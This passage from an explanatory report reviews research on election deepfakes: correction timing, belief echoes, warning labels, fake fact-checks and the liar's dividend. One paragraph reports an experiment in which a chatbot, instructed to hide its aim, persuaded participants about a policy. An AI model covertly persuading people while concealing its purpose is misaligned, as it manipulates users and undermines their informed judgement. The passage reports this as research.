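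Surveys are also far too small to detect small shifts in votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of half a point in a close race, a simple experiment would need about 157,000 people who saw the fake and as many who did not. If Barari and colleagues split their 5,724 participants evenly among the six versions of the feed, a simple comparison of votes between two of those groups could reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more. Researchers need fewer people if they ask each person's voting intention beforehand, but still more than a few hundred. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it cannot reliably detect a shift of a few tenths of a point.

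A randomised trial would solve the problem of comparison, but it would mean deceiving real voters about a real candidate just before an election, which no ethics committee should allow. Campaigns already pay to show AI ads, so they could run a milder version by picking at random which districts see an AI ad and which see a conventional ad with the same message, then comparing the official results. Researchers without a campaign's cooperation could compare neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's boundary, where viewers are similar but see different ads. This comparison would be less reliable, because campaigns buy airtime where they expect it to help and usually run other ads at the same time.

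Turnout is easier to study than vote choice, because American states record who voted, though not for whom. About 20,000 people in New Hampshire received the fake Biden call, according to Washington University in St. Louis. A researcher with the list of numbers could match the recipients to the turnout records and compare them with similar voters who did not get the call. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if the call had kept all 20,000 at home.

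For a clip like the Slovak one, the platforms hold the most important missing data, because they could count how many accounts in each town played the recording before the polls closed. Researchers could then check whether Progressive Slovakia did worse than expected from its earlier results in the towns where more people had heard it. The recording would still need to have spread unevenly by accident, for example because a large local Facebook group happened to share it. Otherwise, the towns that heard it most might be the ones that already distrusted Šimečka.

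## Do corrections restore belief and reputation?

A fact-check can win back a voter whom a candidate lost to a fake recording only if the voter sees the fact-check before voting and then changes their mind about the candidate as well as the recording. Experiments provide strong evidence that fact-checks change minds about the recording, but the results are mixed on whether people then think better of the candidate. Outside experiments, most people who come across a false story never see the fact-check.

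### How a claim outlives its correction

Psychologists first studied the continued influence effect with nonpolitical stories. In the classic design, as described in *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants read that a warehouse caught fire and that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly. Later they learn that the claim about the materials was untrue. When asked why the fire spread so fast, they often still mention the flammable materials.

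People keep relying on corrected information even when they remember the correction. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and then that police no longer suspected them. Some participants later said the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers because they spoke an Aboriginal language, a detail that was not in the report. Most participants could recall the correction when asked.

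One explanation is that people fail to update their picture of events. Some reject the correction. Others accept it but are left with no cause for the fire, so they return to the old one because they are more comfortable with a complete story than one with a gap. Mickelberg and colleagues cite experiments in which giving people another cause, such as arson, made the effect disappear.

The rival explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction in memory, but the correction fades first. Someone who heard Marsh's recording on Friday and read the fact-check on Saturday might remember by Tuesday only that there was something about a donor and a hospital.

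The right fact-check depends on which explanation is correct. If corrections fail because they leave a gap in the story, the newspaper should fill it by explaining who made the recording and how, if anyone knows. If they fail because people forget them, the newspaper should make the correction memorable and repeat it until polling day.

### Tags before, during and after a headline

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations by varying when people learned the truth. Across two experiments, 2,683 participants rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media, half true and half invented. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it beside the headline, a third saw it just after, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

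Tags shown after the headline cut misjudgements a week later by 25.3%, while tags beside the headline cut them by 8.6%. Tags shown before it raised misjudgements by 6.6% in one experiment and cut them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues favour the memory explanation because the early tags worked worst. If people's refusal to update were the problem, those tags should have worked best, since a reader who already knows that a headline is false has nothing to update. They think a late tag works like the answer to a quiz question, which people remember better once they have made a guess.

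The 25.3% figure includes mistakes about both true and false headlines, but a deepfake is always false. For false headlines alone, the late tag lowered average belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and the tag beside the headline lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the late tag's advantage came from helping people recognise true headlines. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that tagging a deepfake after people see it works at least as well as tagging it while they see it, but only weak evidence that it works better.

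The study also tested only a narrow form of early correction, a single word on a separate screen immediately before the headline. Participants received no explanation of why a headline was false, no lesson in how manipulation works, and no warning days ahead, so the result is little evidence about inoculation, which teaches people to spot false claims or techniques in advance. Participants also rated every headline as they read it, so they had already made a guess that the late tag could confirm or correct. People scrolling through a feed may not make one, and Brashier and colleagues acknowledge that this could shrink the late tag's advantage.

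### Lies by a politician and lies about one

Brashier and colleagues measured belief in headlines but not opinions of the people in the stories. Many of the experiments that do measure opinions of politicians use false statements that the politicians made themselves. Aird and colleagues, for instance, showed 370 Australians real statements by Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, who then led the country's two main parties, followed by a short fact-check of each statement. Belief in the false statements fell sharply, even among people who favoured the politician's party. Support for the politician, which combined voting intention, warmth and perceived honesty, fell only when four of the five statements were false. Support did not change when participants saw four true and four false statements.

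Americans seem to mind politicians' false statements less than Australians do. Aird and colleagues compared their results with a similar American study of statements by Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. When most of the statements were false, warmth towards the politician fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Australia, but only from 0.45 to 0.43 in the United States. An earlier experiment on Trump's campaign claims, *Processing political misinformation*, found no sign that an equal mix of confirmed and refuted statements lost him votes. Republicans who did not support him became slightly more willing to vote for him, by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale after a week. Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023), in *Would I lie to you?*, describe similar results from a 2020 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others, in which fact-checks changed beliefs but not feelings about Trump. In Prike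 and colleagues' own study, however, British participants became less willing to vote for politicians of their own party after reading fact-checks of those politicians.

Voters may react more strongly to fact-checks of politicians they don't yet know. In *Fact‐checking election‐campaign misinformation*, 406 people took part in a simulated election between fictional candidates in an unfamiliar country, and fact-checks of the candidates' misleading statements had large effects.

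In all of these experiments the politician said something false, so a fact-check should lower their reputation if it affects it at all. With a deepfake, the politician is the victim, and a successful fact-check should restore their reputation. Trump's supporters may have forgiven him because they cared more about other things, but that doesn't help predict whether Peter would forgive Marsh for something she never did. The common summary that fact-checks change beliefs but not attitudes is therefore weak evidence about deepfakes, to the extent that it rests on experiments like these.

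### What remains after a false accusation

False accusations against a candidate are a much closer match. Emily Thorson, the political scientist who named belief echoes, reports in *Belief Echoes* (2016) that she found them in three experiments even when the correction came immediately, which she calls the "gold standard" of journalistic fact-checking. Her 2014 dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, distinguishes two ways they arise. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises because the accusation moves people's feelings more than the denial does. A cognitive echo involves reasoning. For example, a voter accepts that Marsh never promised to close the hospital, but decides that a story like this would not have come up unless something was wrong with her.

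In one of Thorson's experiments, according to Mickelberg and colleagues, the false story was that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. After the correction, people still rated him lower than a control group did, but only if he belonged to the opposing party. A lingering effect like this would lose a real candidate few votes.

*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that false accusations still affected people's views of candidates after being refuted, even without party loyalty to reinforce them. In two online experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans in the main analyses, participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct followed by a factual refutation, some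 faced an unrefuted accusation, and some faced none. Each participant rated candidates of all three kinds, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings across them.

Immediately after the posts, participants rated the wrongly accused candidates lower than those who had not been accused (d = 0.56 in one experiment and 0.50 in the other). Half an hour later the gap had fallen to 0.27 in both experiments, and after two days it was still 0.27. These values are larger than they would be in a comparison of separate groups, so they are not directly comparable with the d of 0.60 from Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery video. The refutations had still removed most of the harm. Unrefuted accusations lowered candidates' ratings from their starting level by a d of about 1.3, compared with a little under 0.4 for refuted ones.

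Participants also chose which of two candidates they would vote for. They were less likely to choose a candidate who had faced a refuted accusation than one with a clean record (d between 0.22 and 0.26), and this was still true two days later. The candidates were invented, and participants knew them only from two posts and a biography, but the result shows that an accusation can still affect voting decisions after it has been corrected.

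Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the lower ratings persisted because people forgot the refutations. Participants did remember accusations better than refutations. But the lower ratings persisted even in cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen, with a gap of 0.34 after two days. The same check on voting choices was inconclusive because too few cases remained. So forgetting the refutation cannot be the whole explanation, at least for opinions of people. Thorson's affective echo fits the ratings better because it does not require forgetting.

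Mickelberg and colleagues are more sceptical that reputational damage outlasts a correction. In three experiments with about 300 people each, participants read a series of statements about a fictional man called John. One statement, different in each experiment, said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. A later message withdrew it. John remained significantly less likeable than in the control group only in the experiment with the dog. Across all three experiments, the estimated remaining damage was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 points of damage to 0.09 points of benefit.

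| Accusation | Loss of likeability without a retraction | Loss with a retraction | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.74 points | 0.15 points | 80% |
| Kicking the dog | 1.51 points | 0.31 points | 79% |
| Cutting down the tree | 0.69 points | None | All |

The ratings are on a seven-point scale. The retraction undid about the same share of the damage in the first two experiments, but people found the dog story so repellent that the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. A correction may therefore leave a worse reputation after a vicious accusation than after a mild one, even if it works equally well on both. This interpretation is not established, because the experiments were small and the retraction may have undone all the damage from the affair story.

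### Two deepfake experiments with opposite results

Dan and Hameleers's team each tested fact-checks on people who had watched a deepfake. In Dan's experiment, a fact-check undid much or all of the harm from a fake scandal video. In the experiment by Hameleers's team, a fact-check made viewers believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation.

Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber ran an experiment in 2021 and published it in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova, the American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi expressing sympathy with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Some participants saw a fact-check straight after the video. All participants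 answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine footage, but still thought worse of the politicians. The damage was largest among people who already supported the politician, probably because the others had a low opinion of the politician to start with. This is the opposite of Thorson's finding about party, and it is worse for a candidate, because supporters are the people whose votes she can lose. The deepfakes did not change participants' views on the issues. Americans who watched the Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

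### Why the results might differ

The most promising explanation is plausibility. Viewers of an implausible fake may learn little from a fact-check, and few would expect Pelosi to praise people who had stormed the Capitol. A sex or corruption scandal is easy to believe, and if viewers think worse of a politician because they believe it, a fact-check removes their reason. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment by Hameleers and others with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, supports part of this explanation, because its implausible deepfakes were less credible than the plausible one but did more damage.

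It is unclear why someone who doubts that Pelosi said it would think worse of her. This may be an affective echo, in which seeing a politician next to something repulsive is enough to lower opinions of her. Or the averages may hide a minority who believed the video and turned sharply against her. Researchers could test this by checking whether the damage was concentrated among viewers who rated the video as believable. Plausibility also cannot explain every result. The accusations in Cohen and colleagues' posts were ordinary, yet the refutations did not remove all the harm.

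The wording of the fact-checks could matter just as much. Petrova describes them as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. A reader could learn from such a refutation that the claims about immigrants are wrong without learning that Buma never made them. The fact-check could then make him look like a politician who spreads falsehoods, as in the experiments on Trump's statements. The fact-checks did make people doubt the footage more, so they must have conveyed something about its authenticity, but perhaps not clearly enough to clear Buma's name. Dan's fact-check, by contrast, concerned a politician who was innocent of the scandal, so refuting the false claim also refuted the accusation.

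Dan's politician was fictitious, while Pelosi and Buma were well known, but using a fictional target does not guarantee a full repair. Cohen and colleagues also used fictional candidates, and some of the effect clearly remained after the refutations. Clark and Lewandowsky did too, and their specific warning left more than a third of the effect of the bribery confession in place. Familiarity may matter more for whether the damage fades later. The damage to Pelosi did fade, and someone who has had an opinion of her for twenty years can return to it after a few days, but someone who first heard of a council candidate through a fake scandal has no earlier opinion to return to.

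The choice of measure probably explains little of the repair, since Dan found it in attitudes, emotions and voting intentions alike. But the timing of the question can matter. Mickelberg and colleagues cite research in which people who rated someone repeatedly gave more weight to the latest information, while those who gave a single rating at the end gave more weight to what they had read first. An experiment that asks for an opinion after the video and again after the fact-check may therefore make the fact-check look more effective than it is.

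Delay doesn't explain the conflict either, if the fact-check in Hameleers's experiment failed from the start. Petrova describes the damage as immediate and says it faded over the following days.

The experiments may also disagree less than the reports of them suggest, because a study can find no significant repair even when a correction repaired some of the damage. Suppose the 1,500 or so participants in each country formed four equal groups of 375. A simple comparison of two groups could then reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.2 or more. The deepfake of von der Leyen lowered ratings of her integrity by d = 0.3. A fact-check that repaired half of that damage would raise ratings by only 0.15 and would probably look like a failure. Hameleers's team questioned people more than once, which makes a study more sensitive, but they could still have missed a partial repair.

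### Which fades first, the damage or the correction

If Marsh's reputation recovers on its own within a few days, a fake in September does her little harm even if nobody corrects it. If people instead remember the accusation but forget the correction, the fake could hurt her again in November.

The evidence for recovery comes mainly from Hameleers's experiment, where the damage had largely gone five days after the first survey. But its participants saw the fake in isolation, whereas in a real campaign an opponent would keep mentioning it. Even within the experiment, Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, although they did not find it more believable. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment on unknown candidates, the remaining damage was as large after two days as after half an hour.

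The effects of corrections fade too. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, based on two surveys of the same people around a fact-check of a false claim from the 2017 British election campaign, reports that the fact-check reduced belief only in the short term. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) reviews seven studies of corrections to false claims about American elections, such as that the vote was rigged. Five of the six corrections tested on specific beliefs improved at least one of them, and none made people more convinced of a false claim. The review found limited evidence that the benefits last. The effects were strongest on the exact claim corrected, and these lasted better than the weaker effects on general confidence in elections.

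For a late fake, it hardly matters that the damage fades and that readers forget the correction. Marsh's recording came out four days before the vote. The damage from the Pelosi and Buma fakes took longer than that to fade, and many readers of Saturday's correction would still remember it when they voted. The correction's immediate effect on the harm matters more, and Dan's and Hameleers's results conflict on how large that effect is.

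### An experiment that could decide it

A better experiment would use the same procedure for every kind of fake. Researchers would make deepfakes of both well-known and unknown politicians, with either plausible or implausible content. For each of these four combinations, one group would see no fake, one would see the fake, and one would see the fake followed by a fact-check stating plainly that the politician never said or did this. Participants would answer questions about belief, opinion and vote choice in that session and again a week later. Because answering the first questions might affect later answers, the researchers could question some people only in the later session.

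The study would need about 700 people in each of its twelve groups, or 8,400 in total, to distinguish a fact-check that undoes all of the damage from one that undoes half, assuming the deepfake lowers opinions by d = 0.3. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, 402 of the 517 participants remained in the analysis after two days. A similar loss would mean recruiting about 10,800 people. Online survey companies can supply that many, and the study would probably cost less than a single day of television advertising in a competitive Senate race.

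A second version of the fact-check that only rebuts the statements in the video would test whether the wording explains the failure to restore Buma's reputation. Researchers would also need to choose their known politicians carefully, because a video could do little damage to someone whom every participant already loves or hates. A moderately familiar governor would be a better choice than a president.

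### How few people see the correction

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the correction. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) examined how often rumours are fact-checked outside such experiments. Of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections that circulated on Twitter (now X), the researchers found fact-checks for only 63 (47%). Rumours that spread widely were not much more likely to be checked. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting, which are harder to check because they often rest on one person's account. The fake Biden call, which tried to keep people from voting, shows how much harm a false claim in this area could do.

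For the rumours that were fact-checked, the median delay was four days, and by then 79% of the posts about the rumour had appeared. At that pace, the fact-check of Marsh's recording would come out on polling day. Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation, 12,510 posts compared with more than a million others. Most of the people who shared them were also poorly placed to help. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours but only 10% of the posts with fact-checks of them. Left-leaning users wrote about 80% of those fact-check posts.

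These figures may exaggerate the problem for a deepfake of a famous candidate. Wack, Duskin and Hodel counted only posts with a link to a formal fact-check, so they missed denials by candidates, television reports and replies saying that a story was false. The 1.2% is a share of posts, and a single fact-check from a large account may reach more people than hundreds of ordinary posts. But a study they cite of the 2016 US election also suggests that reach is low. Fewer than 3% of people who saw an article containing misinformation read the matching fact-check.

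The repair therefore depends on the share of exposed voters who see the correction as well as on how much of the harm it undoes for them:

votes won back = votes moved × share who see the correction in time × share of the harm undone

The fake in the earlier example of an election with a million voters moved 1,000 votes. Assuming that votes recover in proportion to opinions, the correction would win back:

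| Share of exposed voters who see the correction | Half of the harm undone | 80% undone | All undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 votes | 24 votes | 30 votes |
| 25% | 125 votes | 200 votes | 250 votes |
| 75% | 375 votes | 600 votes | 750 votes |

A perfect fact-check with the reach measured in 2016 does less than a mediocre one that reaches a quarter of the audience. At the usual reach of corrections, a candidate gets back a few dozen votes whether Dan or Hameleers is right, so their disagreement matters only if corrections reach far more people.

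Showing a correction to more people does not always help the candidate, because it also tells some of them about an accusation they had never heard. Thorson raises this as an ethical concern for fact-checkers. Suppose 20% of voters saw a fake, and a correction undoes four-fifths of the harm to the candidate among people who see both. If every voter sees the correction, and those who had not seen the fake are left with the remaining fifth of the harm, the gain in the first group and the loss in the second cancel out. In general, under these assumptions, showing everyone the correction helps only if the share of voters who have already seen the fake is larger than the share of the harm that the correction leaves behind.

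This is a worst case, because people who first read about a fake in a fact-check never watch the video, and Dan found that fake text did no significant damage to a politician. Still, if a fake has reached only a few hundred people in one Facebook group, the candidate is probably better off answering it in that group. Only the platforms could target a correction that precisely for a larger audience.

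## Do labels and warnings neutralise a fake?

Few people who see a fake see the fact-check, but a label is more likely to reach them because the platform attaches it to the item itself. If labels worked perfectly, a platform could leave the fake recording of Helen Marsh online without it winning her rival any more votes. In experiments, labels and warnings make people rely less on a fake, but part of its influence usually remains, and labelling some items also changes how people judge others. Most of the evidence concerns belief, and none of the main experiments on labels asked participants how they would vote.

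### Labels about origin and labels about truth

Some labels, such as "AI-generated", state how an item was made, while others state that it is false or misleading. Either kind can apply without the other. A cartoon of Marsh as a superhero may be AI-generated without deceiving anyone, whereas the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi was misleading but involved no AI. People seem to notice the difference in wording. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people took "AI generated" as a statement about origin but "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs that someone meant to mislead them.

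*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner under the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

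Every label lowered belief modestly. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (comparable to Cohen's d), "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The largest reduction in the second experiment, 0.34, came from a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. Participants apparently took "AI-generated" as a hint that the claim was untrue, although the words don't imply this.

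The "AI-generated" label reduced people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and both figures could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share. Origin labels may therefore leave a fake's audience as large as before, which matters to a candidate because every share can bring in new viewers.

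Wittenberg and colleagues had no group that never saw the image, so their figures cannot show what share of the false belief the labels removed. They also asked about the claim, not the person in the picture.

### What viewers did with a warned confession

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on an official's faked bribery confession include a baseline, a control group that could not hear the confession. In the second experiment, a warning about the specific video undid about 63% of the fake's effect on average ratings of guilt, measured on a seven-point scale.

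The researchers also asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words. They then counted the people who thought the official, John Carter, guilty because of what the video showed:

| Version shown in the second experiment | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine video (same script, played by an actor) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
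| Control, with the confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

By this count, the specific warning did slightly worse, undoing (86.5 − 47.1) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4), or about 52%, of the effect. Both percentages are rough because the groups were small, but either way much of the influence remained.

The specific warning read "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The generic warning only reminded people that deepfakes exist. It did not make them more likely to think the video they saw was a deepfake, yet it cut the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did. It also cut the rating for the genuine video, from 2.18 to 1.49. People seem to have become less willing to condemn anyone based on a video, whether or not they had a reason to doubt it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings.

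In the first of the other two, simpler experiments, with 175 Americans, 53.3% of those who watched the deepfake after a specific warning thought Carter guilty because of it, against 12.0% in the control group. This was the only one of the three experiments with a question close to an electoral one, which was whether Carter was suitable for a public position. On a scale where higher numbers mean less suitable, warned viewers averaged 1.45 and the control group 0.13, a large difference (d = 1.02). No group watched the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse his standing would have been without one.

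The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video the researchers generated from scratch with AI, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The specific warning cut the share of participants convinced by the video that she had done so from 87.5% to 56.0%. This time there was no control group.

Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video, so disbelief alone doesn't explain its influence. Among participants who had received a warning and said the video was a deepfake, 53.8% in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. They resemble Peter, who accepted that Marsh's recording was fake but stayed annoyed with her.

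Two things weaken that comparison. Participants decided for themselves whether to believe the warning, so those who did may differ in other ways from the control group. Those counted as believing it also seem to include people who answered only "maybe" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and someone unsure whether a confession is fake can reasonably think the man might be guilty.

A more serious problem is what Clark and Lewandowsky call "nested fiction": Carter, his video and the story around him were all made up. Some participants may have judged his guilt as they would a film villain's, within the story. If so, the experiments overstate how much a known fake influences judgements of a real person. The researchers found no sign of this in the written explanations, but they don't rule it out.

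The explanations also suggest that warnings may persuade fewer people as fakes improve, because people seem to rely more on what they see in the video than on the warning. In the second experiment, 28 of the 34 people (82%) who saw the deepfake after a specific warning thought it was fake. Of these 28, 71% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 43% mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, which used a video made with a newer kind of software, only 60% of those warned thought it was fake. The videos and the participants also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

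### When someone else makes the accusation

A fake can also damage a politician who never appears in it. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, using two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Clark and Lewandowsky are co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier results, but its groups of about 250 people were several times as large as those in the earlier work.

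In two experiments, participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The control group only read about the accident. Some viewers first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". In both experiments the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him significantly more likely to be guilty than the control group did.

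The researchers had hoped that viewers would discount the accusation further if they distrusted the witness. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The socialite's accusation, shown with a warning, still had about half the effect of the doctor's accusation without one. The warning made more difference when the witness was introduced as a doctor, possibly because viewers already doubted the socialite.

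Discrediting the speaker would be a poor remedy in any case. The person whose face appears in a deepfake is usually also a victim, and Spearing and colleagues point out that attacking her credibility could harm her unfairly.

The researchers explain the remaining influence the same way psychologists explain the results of the warehouse fire experiment. A warning discredits the story that Whittaker was driving but doesn't identify the driver, so people go back to the only name they have. If this is right, a label might do more if it also explained who made the fake and why, or how someone detected it. The researchers suggest testing such labels but have not done so yet.

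### How much a late label can do

These warnings all came before the video, on their own or in a prominent place, so they are a best case for labels that platforms add later. If the platform labels Marsh's recording on Sunday, people who heard it on Friday or Saturday will see the label only if they come across the recording again. New listeners may also overlook it. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, although they had only one post to look at.

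For someone who does see the label after the video, the delay itself may not matter much, since the headline experiments by Brashier and colleagues found that tags worked at least as well afterwards. The main problem is reach, and a rough formula shows how quickly the benefit shrinks:

votes saved = votes the fake would move × share of viewers who arrive after the label × share of them who notice it × share of the harm undone

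Take the fake that would move 1,000 votes in an election with a million voters. Suppose 40% of its viewers see it after the platform has labelled it, half of those notice the label, and the label undoes 63% of the harm, as the specific warning did in the bribery experiment. The label would then save 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 126 votes. If everyone noticed the label, it would save 252. The calculation assumes that votes change in proportion to ratings of guilt, which no one has tested, and it ignores earlier viewers who see the item again.

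### Why labels on text are a weaker guide

Two large studies tested labels on text, where "AI-generated" means only that software wrote the words, which may be true. On a realistic video of a candidate, the same label suggests that the events shown never happened.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Half saw a note at the end labelling the article as generated by ChatGPT. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. The participants were a random sample of the British public, which makes the result unusually solid for this field, but the article was about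 a policy rather than a person.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that the EU's "AI-generated" label did not make a chatbot less persuasive. In the last week of July 2026, just before the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act came into force, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

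The label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone, with or without the label, already knew they were talking to a machine, so the label gave them no new information. The researchers say their result does not settle whether labels help in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what made an item.

A similar distinction probably applies to campaign videos. An "AI-generated" label tells viewers something important about a realistic clip of Marsh promising to close the hospital. It adds little to an ad that shows her as a cartoon vampire draining the hospital's blood bank, because viewers can already see that it isn't real. If the ad still damages her, it does so through the unpleasant association, which the label doesn't remove.

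### What labels do to everything else

Experiments that show people only fakes cannot detect whether labels harm genuine content, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them. But because participants partly relied on the label instead of judging the claim, they also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

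A cheap fake such as the slowed Pelosi video would carry no AI label, and it might look more trustworthy in a feed where other videos did. Psychologists had already seen a similar "implied truth effect" with labels about truth. When Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false stories, people found the unlabelled ones more credible, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how they chose which items to label.

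The size of this harm depends on how many false items a platform leaves unlabelled. Fact-checkers covered only 47% of the rumours that Wack, Duskin and Hodel found in the 2022 midterms. If platforms labelled false items at the same rate, slightly more than half would go unlabelled and might gain credibility. It is less certain that AI labels make unlabelled AI images more credible, because Wittenberg and colleagues raise this only as a risk and cite other research that gives some reason to doubt it.

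Labels can also make people distrust honest uses of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Altay and Gilardi in which readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that AI had done all the work. If a campaign used AI only to remove traffic noise from a genuine speech, a label might therefore lead viewers to doubt the speech.

Warnings do the most direct harm when they are attached to genuine videos by mistake. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their specific warning on the genuine video of Carter for some participants, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Such a mistake could help a corrupt official avoid blame. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the same mistake lowered the share only from 83.3% to 78.9%, a difference that may be due to chance, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

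The bribery figures give a rough idea of how accurate a platform's labels need to be. A correct label on a deepfake reduced the share who judged Carter guilty by about 39 points, and a wrong label on genuine footage reduced it by about 24. If a one-point drop matters equally in both cases, labelling does more good than harm as long as more than about 38% of the labelled videos are fakes. The experiment was too small to show that warnings affect fakes more strongly than genuine videos, and if they affect both equally, the threshold is 50%. Most platforms could presumably beat either figure, and automatic labels that rely on a file's own credentials might help. But the calculation leaves out unlabelled items, and wrongly labelling one important genuine video just before a vote could matter more than correctly labelling hundreds of obscure fakes.

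A false label can also be deliberate. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) reports an experiment in which 788 Dutch participants watched a genuine video of the politician Frans Timmermans speaking about the EU's climate plans. Some then read a fake fact-check claiming that the "climate lobby" had fabricated the video with AI. They found the video less credible than participants who had read no fact-check, and the difference remained three days later. Another group read the fake fact-check only after those three days and also found the video less credible. Support for the climate policies did not change.

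In the first round of questions, the fake fact-checks did the most damage among people who thought climate change was urgent, who were also the most likely to agree with Timmermans. Hameleers and Marquart suggest this was because these people cared more about getting the facts right. If the same is true in elections, a fake fact-check meant to discredit a genuine video of Marsh would have the most success with her own supporters.

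### The liar's dividend

Politicians can take advantage of this doubt without making a fake fact-check. The American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2021 and 2022 to test whether such claims benefit politicians.

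Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made offensive remarks. They either read about it or, in two of the experiments, watched a video of it. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely claimed the story was fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents. In the control group, the politician did not respond.

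After written reports, the politician's lie raised support for him by 0.17 standard deviations when he appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when he blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Willingness to vote for him rose by more than the overall support score, which combined several questions. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable.

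Falsely claiming that a video was fake mostly failed. Only one of the four tests found a gain, for politicians who blamed their opponents, in an experiment held just after the November 2022 elections. This reassuring result may be out of date. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022. Convincing AI video has since become much easier to make, so claiming that a clip is fake now sounds more plausible.

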